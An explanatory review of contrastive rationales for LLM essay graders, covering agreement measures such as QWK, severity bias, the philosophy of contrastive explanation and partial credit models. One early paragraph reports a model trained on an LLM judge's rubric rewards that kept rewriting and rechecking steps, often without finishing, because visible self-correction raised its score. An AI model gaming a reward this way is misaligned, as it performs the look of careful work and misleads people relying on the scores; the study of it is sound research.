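# Contrastive rationales for grading: explaining why a response earns one score rather than its neighbours

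## Scores, rubrics and what it means for a grader to be consistent

A contrastive rationale is a written explanation of why a piece of work earns one score rather than the score next to it. For an essay marked 4 out of 6, ordinary comments list what is good and bad about it, while a contrastive rationale explains why it earned a 4 rather than a 3 or a 5. Researchers have taken up the idea because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now grade a lot of work and often give a score one point away from the one a trained person would give. Researchers usually hope that contrast will make these graders more "consistent", a word that covers four properties, though in practice a grader can have some of them without the others.

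### Scales, rubrics and raters

A response is what the grader scores, such as a student essay, a short answer or another model's output. The scale is ordered, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as big as the step from 5 to 6. A rubric describes what earns each score. A holistic rubric has one score for the whole response, while an analytic rubric has a separate score for each trait, such as organisation or grammar.

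Human raters seldom work from the rubric alone. At the Texas Education Agency, which runs the state's school tests, committees first review sample responses and write scoring guidance, and scorers train on that guidance along with the rubric. Researchers use the scores trained raters give, called "human scores" from here on, as the standard for judging automated graders.

An LLM grader, or "LLM judge" in much of the literature, gets the rubric and the response in a prompt and returns a score. Rangel and Davalos (2026) used a typical set-up in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. They told each model that it was an expert essay rater, gave it the official six-level rubric and the essay, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence rationale.

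In Texas, an automated engine already scores written answers first, and the Texas Education Agency then routes at least a quarter of them to human scorers. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested LLM grading on national exams and found that the errors often fell within the range of variation between human graders. Developers also use LLM graders to compare other models. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty left after ten repeated runs of the LLM judge was about as large as the typical gap between adjacently ranked models.

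The third use is training, where a grader's score becomes the reward that a model learns to increase, so a flaw in the grader spreads to the model. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, examined a model trained on rubric scores from an LLM judge. In 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems, the model kept rewriting and rechecking its own steps, often without finishing, because visible self-correction raised the rubric score.

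### Four things people call consistency

In the simplest sense, a grader is consistent if the same model, given the same prompt and response, gives the same score each time. Results vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), one model gave the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of responses, and another did so for 92.3%.

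Some of the variation between a grader's runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly an LLM picks each next word. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM graders score 977 Brazilian exam essays and had 11 of them score 1,400 American ones. Depending on the grader, between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance came from using a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0. An operator can therefore remove a good deal of this variation by lowering the temperature.

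A second property is that different models give the same essay the same score. Sunkavalli's graders did badly on this. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on average over the same essays.

A consistent grader should also be stable when someone rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave graders the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order and a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores tended to shift more for methods that worked directly from the rubric text than for their own method, which fixes one reading of the rubric and reuses it. Individual scores could have moved more than this overall measure shows. In Sunkavalli's audit, the ordering of graders from lenient to harsh stayed largely the same after a paraphrase in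 Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but changed much more in English, where the correlation was 0.56.

The fourth property, agreement with human scores, is the only one that compares the grader with something other than itself or other models. Below, "repeatability" means getting the same score on another run, from another model or under a reworded rubric, and "agreement" means only closeness to human scores.

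A grader can be consistent and still be wrong about every essay. For example, human raters might give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, while an LLM grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4 each time it runs. The LLM scores could stay the same even if the rubric were paraphrased or the grader were replaced by another model with the same bias. Averaging a hundred runs would not help, because every run scores each essay one point too low.

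Tiwari's two models come close to this in practice. The one that repeated its score on 97.3% of responses had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, and the other had a correlation of 0.340. The nine human annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people can't explain the models' low correlations. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence about newer ones, but the same logic applies. Sunkavalli, whose panel included much stronger models, writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

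### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which the grader and the human give the same score. Agreement within one point, also called adjacent agreement, includes responses where the two scores differ by one point. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) defends this looser measure on the usual ground that a one-point gap often reflects acceptable differences of interpretation. In the example above, exact agreement is 0% and agreement within one point is 100%.

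Agreement within one point greatly overstates how well graders perform. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 1,000 student essays and found exact agreement of 36–49% and agreement within one point of 82–95%. Human raters had given 85% of those essays a 2, 3 or 4, so a program that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would have agreed within one point on 85% of them. It would have agreed exactly on 37%.

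Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard answer to that problem. It compares the grader's errors with the errors that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

Textbooks define quadratic weighted kappa using two tables of score pairs and a matrix of weights. Vaughn and Justice derived a simpler form in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences between scores are squared, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

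In the four-essay example, each model score is one point below the human score, so the observed mean squared difference is 1. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four model scores, regardless of essay. The 16 squared differences add up to 56, so their mean is 3.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71, which is more than a quarter below the maximum of 1 even though the grader ranked the essays perfectly. Adding one point to each model score would reduce the observed difference to zero and raise QWK to 1.

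Two other imaginary graders, scoring the same four essays, show what the measures can and can't tell apart.

| Grader | Scores | Exact | Within one point | QWK | QWK after correcting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Always one point low | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| One point off, either way | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
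| Gives everything a 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 25% | 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Exact agreement puts the grader that reads nothing in first place. QWK puts it last, which is the main reason to prefer QWK.

The chance figure in QWK equals the variance of the human scores, plus the variance of the model scores, plus the squared gap between the two averages, so the same mistakes can produce a different QWK on a different set of essays. If the human scores had been 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the grader had again been one point low throughout, QWK would have been 0.33 instead of 0.71. This makes it risky to compare QWK values across datasets. Squaring the differences also treats all steps on the scale as equal, and Vaughn and Justice note that some researchers reject this assumption for essay scores.

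*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, gives 0.70 as the preferred QWK between automated and human scores. The grader that is always one point low meets that standard even though none of its scores are correct.

In Rangel and Davalos's test, none of the 18 open-weight models reached the agreement of 0.745 that earlier work reports between human raters on this dataset. The best open-weight model's agreement with human raters was 0.604, and the median was 0.481, slightly below the median of 0.529 between pairs of models. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.748, about the same as the human raters, but on a subset of only 50 essays.

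Human scores are a convention and contain errors, as that last figure shows. Human graders also reward length. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the number of words in the essay, against a median of 0.42 for the models, and a formula based only on word count, tuned on 100 human-scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.688. Some of the disagreement between models and human graders may arise because the models give less credit for length.

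### Severity bias, and what a constant cannot fix

A grader that always scores one point below human raters has a severity bias, and one that always scores above them has a leniency bias. Correlation cannot detect either, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's 12 graders all had correlations with the human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average difference from the human scores ranged from 30 points too high to 189 points too low. Two trained raters scored each American essay, and their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale.

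Reports conflict on whether LLMs grade too harshly or too leniently. For most of the graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 96.9% to 99.5% of the errors on one set of essays were scores below the reference score. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a study that found the opposite. Rangel and Davalos found both tendencies among 18 models, 12 of which graded too harshly, with average bias ranging from −0.49 to +0.28 points. Their results support their conclusion that such reports describe particular models rather than LLM scoring in general.

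A constant bias is easy to correct, since a few dozen human-scored essays are enough to estimate it and subtraction removes it. Real graders also compress the scale. In the same test, 97% of model scores were 2, 3 or 4. Essays that human raters gave a 6 got 4.00 from the models on average, and essays that human raters gave a 1 got 2.15. These errors run in opposite directions, so no single constant can correct both. When Sunkavalli corrected each grader's average using 100 human-scored essays, the typical error (root mean squared) fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained, and any method that claims to improve the grading of individual responses has to reduce it.

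### Near misses and "adjacent confusion"

Quality varies more or less continuously, and a scale cuts it into bands. Two graders who almost agree about an essay can fall on opposite sides of a cut and give scores one point apart. For their scores to differ by two points, they must disagree by more than the full width of a band. Near misses are therefore the natural error on any ordered scale, for people and models alike. In *RefGrader* (2025), where LLMs graded competition proofs from 0 to 7, most wrong grades were adjacent to the right ones. In Rangel and Davalos's test, about seven in eight of the best open-weight model's errors were by one point.

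In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "adjacent confusion" for cases where the model predicts a score next to the one a human gave. They suspect that ordinary prompts encourage this error by asking for an overall evaluation and a number without requiring the model to compare neighbouring scores. They propose having the model explain why the essay should not get the neighbouring scores.

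Adjacent confusion can have different causes. A grader that is always one point low and a grader that is one point off in either direction both show only adjacent confusion. Adding one point to every score would correct the first grader, while the second has to judge each essay more accurately. Both models that Jin and colleagues prompted in the ordinary way scored systematically low, so a gain in QWK in their study could come from better decisions at the boundaries between scores or simply from higher scores.

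### The ASAP essays

Jin and colleagues tested on ASAP, a dataset used in much of the research on automated essay scoring. It comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored. QWK was the competition's only measure. The dataset contains 12,978 English essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, written for eight tasks: two argumentative, four that respond to a source text and two narrative. The average length for each task ranges from about 150 to 650 words. Rangel and Davalos used ASAP 2.0, a newer collection that contains only source-based argumentative essays, all scored from 1 to 6.

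The eight original tasks have very different scales. Two run from 0 to 3, two from 0 to 4, and the others from 1 to 6, 2 to 12, 0 to 24 and 0 to 60. The choice of scale matters for LLM graders in general. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the closest match with human scores on 0–5. Scale matters even more for methods that compare neighbouring scores. These are a third of the scale apart on a 0–3 task, where a rubric can describe the difference between a 2 and a 3. They are a sixtieth apart on the 0–60 task, and it is hard to imagine a rubric that could describe the difference between a 41 and a 42.

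## How a contrastive rationale differs from a justification of one score

A single-score justification gives reasons for one score and mentions no other. It can be accurate in every detail and still not explain why the response didn't get an adjacent score. Philosophers of explanation have studied the same gap for decades, and the definition of a contrastive rationale comes from their work.

### Facts and foils

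Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. To judge an explanation, one has to know which question it answers, and "why P?" is usually short for "why P rather than Q?". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, calls P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, although the right answer depends on it. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

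Miller's own example is closer to grading. An imaginary program sorts pictures of arthropods using a table of their features, and a user asks why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Its eyes and wings don't matter. Six legs would explain why another animal is a beetle rather than a spider, but not why it is a beetle rather than a fly, because flies also have six. Explaining that requires a different feature, such as the number of eyes. In Miller's table, beetles have two eyes and flies have five.

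A good explanation of why an essay got a 4 may not explain why it got a 4 rather than a 3, even though it can't have both scores. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, rejects the view that explaining one outcome also explains why an incompatible one didn't happen, which he calls the exclusion model. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, who has no such gift. It doesn't explain why he won rather than Williams, another high-altitude specialist, though the exclusion model implies that it would, since only one of them could win. Lipton instead argues that a contrastive explanation has to cite a difference, usually a cause that is present for the fact and has no counterpart for the foil.

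A fact can be relevant to an outcome without favouring it over the alternatives. Van Fraassen's chapter *The Pragmatics of Explanation* illustrates this with paresis, an illness that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that few of them get. Syphilis explains why John, rather than his brothers, who didn't have syphilis, got paresis, but not why he got it rather than other people with syphilis. Many comments on essays have the same weakness. "Contains some spelling errors" is relevant to a 4, because it makes a 6 less likely, but it is just as true of most 3s.

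Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben doubts it and thinks traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. The dispute matters little for grading, because the scale already lists the foils. Miller reports that Lipton also held that a contrastive question makes sense only when the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Neighbouring scores fit this condition well, because the descriptions of a 3 and a 4 have much in common. Few students need to hear why their essay is a 4 rather than a 1.

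### The parts of a contrastive rationale

A usable contrastive rationale contains:

- the foil, which is a named neighbouring score
- the clause of the rubric that separates the two levels
- evidence in the response that falls on the assigned score's side of that clause.

A rationale needs the clause to show why the evidence matters, and the evidence to support the grader's claim that the response meets the clause. Miller adds that two complete explanations side by side don't make a contrastive one, so a grader who describes a typical 3 and a typical 4 at length still has to say what separates them in this response.

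A score in the middle of the scale has two neighbours, and the grader needs different evidence to rule out each. To rule out the lower score, the grader has to point to something the response achieves that is missing at that level, and to rule out the higher score, to something that level requires and the response lacks. A list of weaknesses can therefore only explain why the score isn't higher.

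A quick way to test a rationale is to replace the score with a neighbouring one and reread the text. If the text still makes sense, it is a single-score justification. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) gave an LLM a student's story about patience and its human scores, and asked for one sentence explaining each score. Several of the rationales they published fail this test. For the overall score of 11, the model wrote that the essay showed "some basic writing skills" but was "hindered by weaknesses in organization, content, and style". The same words would fit a 9 or a 14. The prompt gave the model the score to defend and didn't ask it to consider another.

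The philosophers' examples are mostly about causes, but a rationale for a score can aim to justify it instead. Miller distinguishes an explanation of how someone reached a decision from a justification, which gives reasons for thinking the decision a good one. A contrastive rationale can correctly place an essay on one side of a boundary even if something else, such as the essay's length, led the grader to the score, so its faithfulness to how the grader reached the score needs to be tested separately.

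### An essay that earned a 4

Hong and colleagues published parts of one ASAP 2.0 essay, along with the output of RULERS, their grading system. The student was urging readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent people overseas to help after the Second World War. The essay's human score was 4 on the scale from 1 to 6. These are some of the phrases that separate a 4 from its neighbours in the rubric:

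| Score | Evidence | Organisation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "appropriate source-based evidence" | "well organized and focused" | "generally free of most errors" |
| 4 | "adequate examples or source-based evidence" | "generally organized and focused" | "some language or mechanics errors" |
| 3 | "inadequate evidence" | "limited organization or focus" | "accumulated errors" |

Here is a single-score justification, invented for illustration:

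> The essay takes a position and supports it with material from the source. Its structure is recognisable, but some points need more explanation and there are some spelling errors.

Every word of it is true of the essay, and it would fit a 3 or a 5 equally well. A two-sided contrast, also invented, might read:

> This is a 4 rather than a 3 because its evidence is adequate. The student argues that the programme helps people understand other countries and supports this with a relevant quotation from the source: "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." It is a 4 rather than a 5 because it is not generally free of errors. The student misspells words in both the introduction ("defineatly", "Saegoing") and the conclusion ("oppurtunity").

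Nobody could use this text to justify a 3 or a 5 without contradicting it. It could still be wrong. Another rater might argue that so many misspellings count as "accumulated errors", which would make the essay a 3. But that rater would have a specific claim to dispute, whereas someone who favours a 3 could accept everything in the single-score justification.

### The published boundary checks

Hong and colleagues asked their model for contrasts of this kind. RULERS scores four traits, and for each one the prompt told the model to explain why the score was not one level higher and not one level lower. They call the answers boundary checks, and published these excerpts for the Cowboys essay:

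| Trait | Score | Boundary check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 4 | A clear recommendation, but reasoning "not consistently insightful enough for a higher level" |
| Evidence | 4 | "uses source-based evidence, but some explanation remains general" |
| Organisation | 3 | "has an introduction and conclusion, but transitions are mechanical" |
| Language | 3 | "Meaning is understandable, but spelling and mechanics errors are visible" |

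Each check gives a strength and then a shortcoming. The shortcomings help explain why the scores aren't higher, although only the check on the claim mentions a higher level. The model doesn't explain outright in any of the four checks why the score isn't lower.

A generous reader could take the strengths as that explanation. This works fairly well for language, because RULERS describes a 2 as having "Frequent errors affecting clarity", and an essay whose meaning is understandable doesn't fit that description. But it fails for organisation, because RULERS describes a 2 as having poor focus or serious coherence problems, and an essay with an introduction and a conclusion can still have either problem.

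The check on the claim also rules out a 6 when it should rule out a 5. The trait received a 4, so the foil above it is a 5, and the rubric says an essay at that score develops its point of view "effectively". The word "insightfully" appears only in the description of a 6.

The published checks also cover only the traits, so none of them explains why the essay as a whole is a 4 rather than a 3. The four trait scores average 3.5, halfway between the two, and a statistical step fitted to human scores then produced the final 4. That step uses numbers such as the trait scores, the essay's length and the model's confidence.

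These excerpts show that a model prompted for both sides of a contrast can produce little more than a balanced comment. They were selected from one essay, so we can't tell from them how often the model neglected the lower score.

### Do ordinary justifications fit one score better than another?

If ordinary justifications were specific to a score, a model and a human who gave an essay different scores should also write noticeably different rationales. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven LLMs score 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 6, and write a rationale for each score. They converted these rationales and those of one human rater into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how closely each pair of vectors pointed in the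 same direction. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no similarity.

Similarity did not clearly fall when the scores differed by one point. For six of the seven models, it was higher on average than when the scores matched, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o (0.457 against 0.452) and Gemini 2.0 had only one email with a one-point difference. Weighting each model's average by its number of emails gives 0.49 for matching scores and 0.52 for scores one point apart. For scores two points apart, it gives 0.45, but from only 14 rationales. These results contradict the 
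statement in Hua and colleagues' discussion that similarity was consistently higher when the scores matched.

This result may show less than it seems to. Before comparing the rationales, Hua and colleagues deleted common words using a standard list, which includes "not", "few", "some", "more" and "very". Neighbouring levels often differ by words like these, and after the deletion "organised" and "not organised" are the same text. The researchers also deleted all Chinese characters, which removed any phrase a rater had quoted from a student's email as evidence. Even without these deletions, two rationales about the same email would share most of their subject matter whatever the scores.

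The study is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary justifications don't distinguish between neighbouring scores. It has 30 emails and one human rater's rationales, and its measure misses much of what separates a 3 from a 4. The models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, are also several generations old. A more direct test would hide the score and see whether readers could work it out from the rationale.

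### Where a contrast is hard to write

The highest and lowest scores have only one neighbour each. A 6 out of 6 needs a contrast only with a 5, and a prompt that always requires a reason the score isn't higher may lead the model to invent a shortcoming. This is a minor problem on a six-point scale, but on a scale from 0 to 3, half of the possible scores are at an end. The lowest score can also differ in kind from the next. In the guidelines that Hua and colleagues used, a 0 is for responses that are off topic, merely restate the prompt or aren't in Mandarin, so the contrast between a 0 and a 1 is mostly about whether the student attempted the task rather than how well they wrote.

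On wide scales, where single points have no description, a score is often the sum of smaller ones. The patience story's 11 is the sum of its scores for style (3), conventions (4), organisation (2) and content (2). Do and colleagues list the scale as 0 to 30, although four traits worth up to 6 points each add up to only 24. A 12 is a vague foil because the student could have reached it by gaining a point on any of the four traits. Lipton makes a similar point about the race. Johnson could have lost in so many ways that nobody can say what would have been different until someone specifies who beat him. For a total score, it makes sense to contrast each trait separately and explain, for example, why organisation got a 2 rather than a 3. This helps only if the rubric describes the points on the trait scales.

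Some rubrics do describe every score point, but in words that barely differ. In the ASAP 2.0 rubric, a 4 "develops a point of view" and a 5 "effectively develops" one, while the evidence is "adequate" at 4 and "appropriate" at 5. A grader can write that an essay is a 4 rather than a 5 because it develops its point of view adequately but not effectively. That sentence names a foil and cites a rubric clause, but it only restates the score in the rubric's words. The invented contrast for the Cowboys essay has a milder form of the same problem, because the rubric doesn't specify whether one relevant quotation is enough to make the evidence adequate.

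Human raters learn in training where to draw such lines. RULERS instead turns the rubric into narrower questions, such as whether the student explains how the evidence supports the position. For the Cowboys essay, the model answered "partly", a more informative reason for withholding a 5 than "not effective". However, an LLM wrote the questions, and its standard for adequate evidence may differ from the raters' standard. Hong and colleagues warn that ambiguities in a vague rubric can carry over into the questions.

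Finally, an essay can be above the boundary in one respect and below it in another. Lipton leaves open what a contrastive explanation requires when several differences conflict, and a holistic rubric often raises this problem. The Cowboys essay got 4s for its claim and evidence and 3s for its organisation and language. A grader could defend a 4 by citing the quotation, or a 3 by citing the spelling, and each rationale would include a foil, a clause and real evidence. To choose between the two scores, the grader would have to explain why one clause outweighs the other, and the published rubric excerpts contain no rule for that.

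### Other methods called contrastive

Researchers on automated grading also use "contrastive" for several other things. The closest is deciding which of two essays is better, where the foil is another response instead of another score. Two essays can both deserve a 4, so a reason for preferring one may not show which score either deserves.

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to texts that belong together and dissimilar vectors to mismatched texts. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, built a grader on this idea. It turns the response and each level of the rubric into vectors and gives the highest probability to the level whose vector is most similar to the response's. This compares neighbouring levels, but only numerically, and the grader writes no text.

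Contrastive decoding uses the difference between two models' predictions to choose the next word, or in this case a score. It does not give a reason for preferring one score to another. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had a large and a small model from the same family score summaries, and subtracted a weighted version of the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's. This cancels part of a bias that the two models share. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, small Qwen models tended to give a 2 where human raters most often gave a 3. The subtraction raised the largest model's rank correlation with human scores from 0.392 to 0.438, averaged over four versions of a five-point scale.

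## When comparing with the two neighbouring scores is enough

A 4 on a six-point scale has five rivals, and a contrastive rationale rules out only the 3 and the 5. Jin and colleagues expect these two comparisons to focus a model on the boundary between scores, draw its attention to more telling evidence and correct errors in both directions. Those are reasons to think the comparisons will help. Concluding that they settle the score takes an argument with two premises:

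- The right score is close to the provisional score, which is the one the grader starts from.
- One score is the most plausible, and plausibility falls steadily on either side of it.

A score that is more plausible than both its neighbours is therefore more plausible than every other score. "Plausible" means likely to be the score that trained human raters would give.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a 4 beats both the 3 and the 5, but the most plausible score is a 2. Plausibility would have to fall from 2 upwards, so a 3 would be at least as plausible as a 4, and the 4 couldn't have beaten it. The same reasoning excludes a 1 or a 6.

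The first premise matters when the provisional score loses to a neighbour. A grader that checks only once can then change the score by only one point, which is too little if the right score is further away. The premise usually held for the models that Rangel and Davalos tested, but those models scored the best essays about two points too low on average, so raising such a score by one point would still leave it too low.

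The argument also assumes that the grader gets each comparison right, which only experiments can show.

### One threshold for each comparison

Test theory, the statistics of exams and questionnaires, has a model made of exactly these comparisons. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, introduced it for answers that can earn some of the marks. If P(k) is the probability that a response gets score k, the partial credit model states that:

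log[P(k) ÷ P(k−1)] = θ − δₖ

Here θ is the quality of the response (in an exam, the ability of the person), and δₖ is the threshold at which scores k and k−1 are equally likely. The answer to "Why a 4 rather than a 3?" therefore depends on whether θ is above δ₄, and the answer to "Why a 4 rather than a 5?" depends on whether it is below δ₅. The log-odds between two scores further apart are the sum of the log-odds for each step between them, so log[P(4) ÷ P(2)] is (θ − δ₃) + (θ − δ₄).

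On a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a response of quality 0.8 differs from the thresholds by 2.3, 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7. A positive difference means that the higher of the two adjacent scores is more probable. Because the thresholds rise, the differences fall and can change from positive to negative only once. The probabilities of the five scores therefore rise to a single peak and then decline: 0.01, 0.08, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.20. Since a 4 is more probable than a 3 or a 5, there is no need to check the 1 or the 2. Andrich and Pedler (2019), in *A law of ordinal random error*, prove in general that thresholds in rising order produce a single peak.

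However, the model doesn't force the thresholds to rise. Andrich regards thresholds in the wrong order as a sign of a problem with the scale, while Tutz (2019) argues in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* that they are compatible with properly ordered categories. Either way, they are a problem for a grader that compares neighbours. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the score between them is never the most likely one for any response, as Linacre (2001) explains in *Rating Scales, Disordering and Inferential Falsification*. This happens when a score covers only a narrow range of quality, for example because raters seldom use it.

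### Winning both comparisons with the wrong score

Suppose that the probabilities of the human scores for an essay are 0.05, 0.34, 0.16, 0.30 and 0.15. This table shows how each score would do if the grader chose it:

| Score given | Chance of exact agreement | Chance of being within one point | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% | 6.08 |
| 2 | 34% | 55% | 2.76 |
| 3 | 16% | 80% | 1.44 |
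| 4 | 30% | 61% | 2.12 |
| 5 | 15% | 45% | 4.80 |

A grader that starts at 4 finds it about twice as likely as either 3 or 5, and stops. A score of 2 is even more likely than 4, but the grader never considers it because the unlikely 3 is in between. In the partial credit model, the threshold between 3 and 4 is lower than the one between 2 and 3, which is the reversal Linacre describes.

Tutz warns against a misreading of the partial credit model that would hide this problem. Masters originally described the thresholds as consecutive steps, as in solving a sum in stages, where someone who has reached level 2 attempts level 3, but Tutz points out that this describes a different model. In the partial credit model, each comparison assumes that the score is one of the two being compared. If the essay is either a 3 or a 4, it has a 65% chance of being a 4, but its overall chance of being a 4 is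 only 30%. A rationale can therefore be right in both comparisons even though the score is probably wrong.

Finding that a grader's thresholds rise may not rule this out, because "threshold" has another meaning in the related graded response model. There, a threshold separates "k or higher" from everything lower, so the thresholds rise by definition. Even the five probabilities above give rising thresholds in that model, at about −2.9, −0.4, 0.2 and 1.7 for a response of quality 0. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded response model to analyse seven LLM graders. It rejects the partial credit model because that model assumes that scores are equally sensitive to quality under every version of a prompt. A good fit to the data isn't enough either. *Modelling ordinal assessments* (Andrich and Pedler, 2019) shows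 that a model can fit the data even when its distribution can't be the result of random error alone, and recommends checking separately for a single peak.

### The most likely score may not be the best one

The best choice in the table is a 2 for exact agreement, but a 3 for squared error, because 3 is the score closest to the distribution's average of 3.16. However, a 3 loses the comparison with each of its neighbours, so a grader that starts there will move to 2 or 4, and either move increases the expected squared error.

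Comparing a score with its neighbours pushes the grader towards a likely score, but researchers usually measure success by QWK, which penalises squared differences and so tends to reward scores close to the average. If an essay might be a 2 or a 4, a 3 will usually give the better QWK. This tendency has limits, because QWK also depends on how widely the grader's scores vary, and a grader that always chooses scores near the middle loses some credit.

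This conflict can occur even when the probabilities have a single peak. Suppose the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 0.40, 0.28, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.04, which fit the partial credit model with thresholds in rising order. A 1 is more likely than its only neighbour and is the most likely score overall, but its expected squared error is 2.54, against 1.34 for a 2. Comparing a score with its two neighbours, or with its only neighbour at the end of the scale, can therefore show that it is the most likely score without showing that it is the best for QWK.

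Experiments with LLM graders also favour averaging. A model assigns a probability to each score it could write next, and an operator can take the average of those scores, weighted by probability, instead of the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that taking the most likely score discards information about uncertainty. The average consistently did better in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), and scoring from the whole distribution usually did better in *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026).

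In the 2025 experiments on the judgment distribution, step-by-step reasoning also often concentrated a model's probability on one score, which brought the average close to the most likely score. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the results. A contrastive rationale written before the score is also reasoning, so it could concentrate the probability on a 4 and hide that a 2 had been a serious possibility. The experiments tested reasoning in general, not contrasts between neighbouring scores.

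### How common is a single peak?

In *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression*, Yamasaki (2026) estimated how many cases in each of 21 datasets with ordered categories have a single-peaked distribution over those categories. None of the datasets contains essay scores, and 16 were made by cutting a numerical measurement into 5 or 10 bands. In 10 of the 12 datasets with four to six categories, more than 90% of cases had a single peak, and the lowest rate among the 12 was 82%. In the nine datasets with nine or ten categories, the rate ranged from 23% to almost 100%, with a median of 60%.

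For comparison, five probabilities chosen at random form a single peak only 13% of the time. The premise is therefore a reasonable default on a short scale but risky on a long one.

The figures for long scales are uncertain, because noise in the estimates can create false dips. For the dataset with the 23% rate, *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (Yamasaki, 2025) had obtained 68% with a different statistical model. It also covered three collections of face photographs, with 26 to 55 possible ages, and fewer than 1% of their distributions had a single peak. Most of the departures from a single peak were small, but even a small dip can stop a grader that compares only neighbours, and on the ASAP task scored from 0 to 60 it could stop the grader many points from the best score.

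LLM graders can also leave some scores on a scale almost unused. Choi and colleagues note that one model may use all five points while another effectively uses three. If a grader hardly ever gives a 3, its choice of a 4 over a 3 can be weak evidence about the essay.

### One answer, scored 1, 7 and 8

Human raters can disagree by far more than one point when a rubric leaves a question open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLMs score the same 15 law exam answers from 0 to 10. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

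One candidate reached the right conclusions about when a company is bound by its directors' dealings, but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception, which is decisive in the model answer. The three examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8. For answers with the right conclusion, the regulation allows 0–1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5–6 if it is acceptable and 7–8 if it is good. It doesn't specify how to treat a missing citation. The first examiner thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two gave credit for an argument that had the same substance as the section but didn't name it.

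The three LLMs that the researchers studied most closely scored the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. All three noticed the missing citation, so the disagreement wasn't about what the candidate had written. If the model that gave a 6 compared it with a 5 and a 7, it would consider only whether the reasoning was acceptable or good, and never the case for a 1. Starting at 1 or 8 wouldn't help either, because the comparisons would stay at that end of the scale.

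The average of the examiners' scores is 5.33, so 5.5 has the smallest squared error of any score the regulation allows. But a 5.5 implies that the reasoning was merely acceptable, which none of the examiners thought. A low squared error is a poor guide here because the compromise score hides a question that someone needs to answer.

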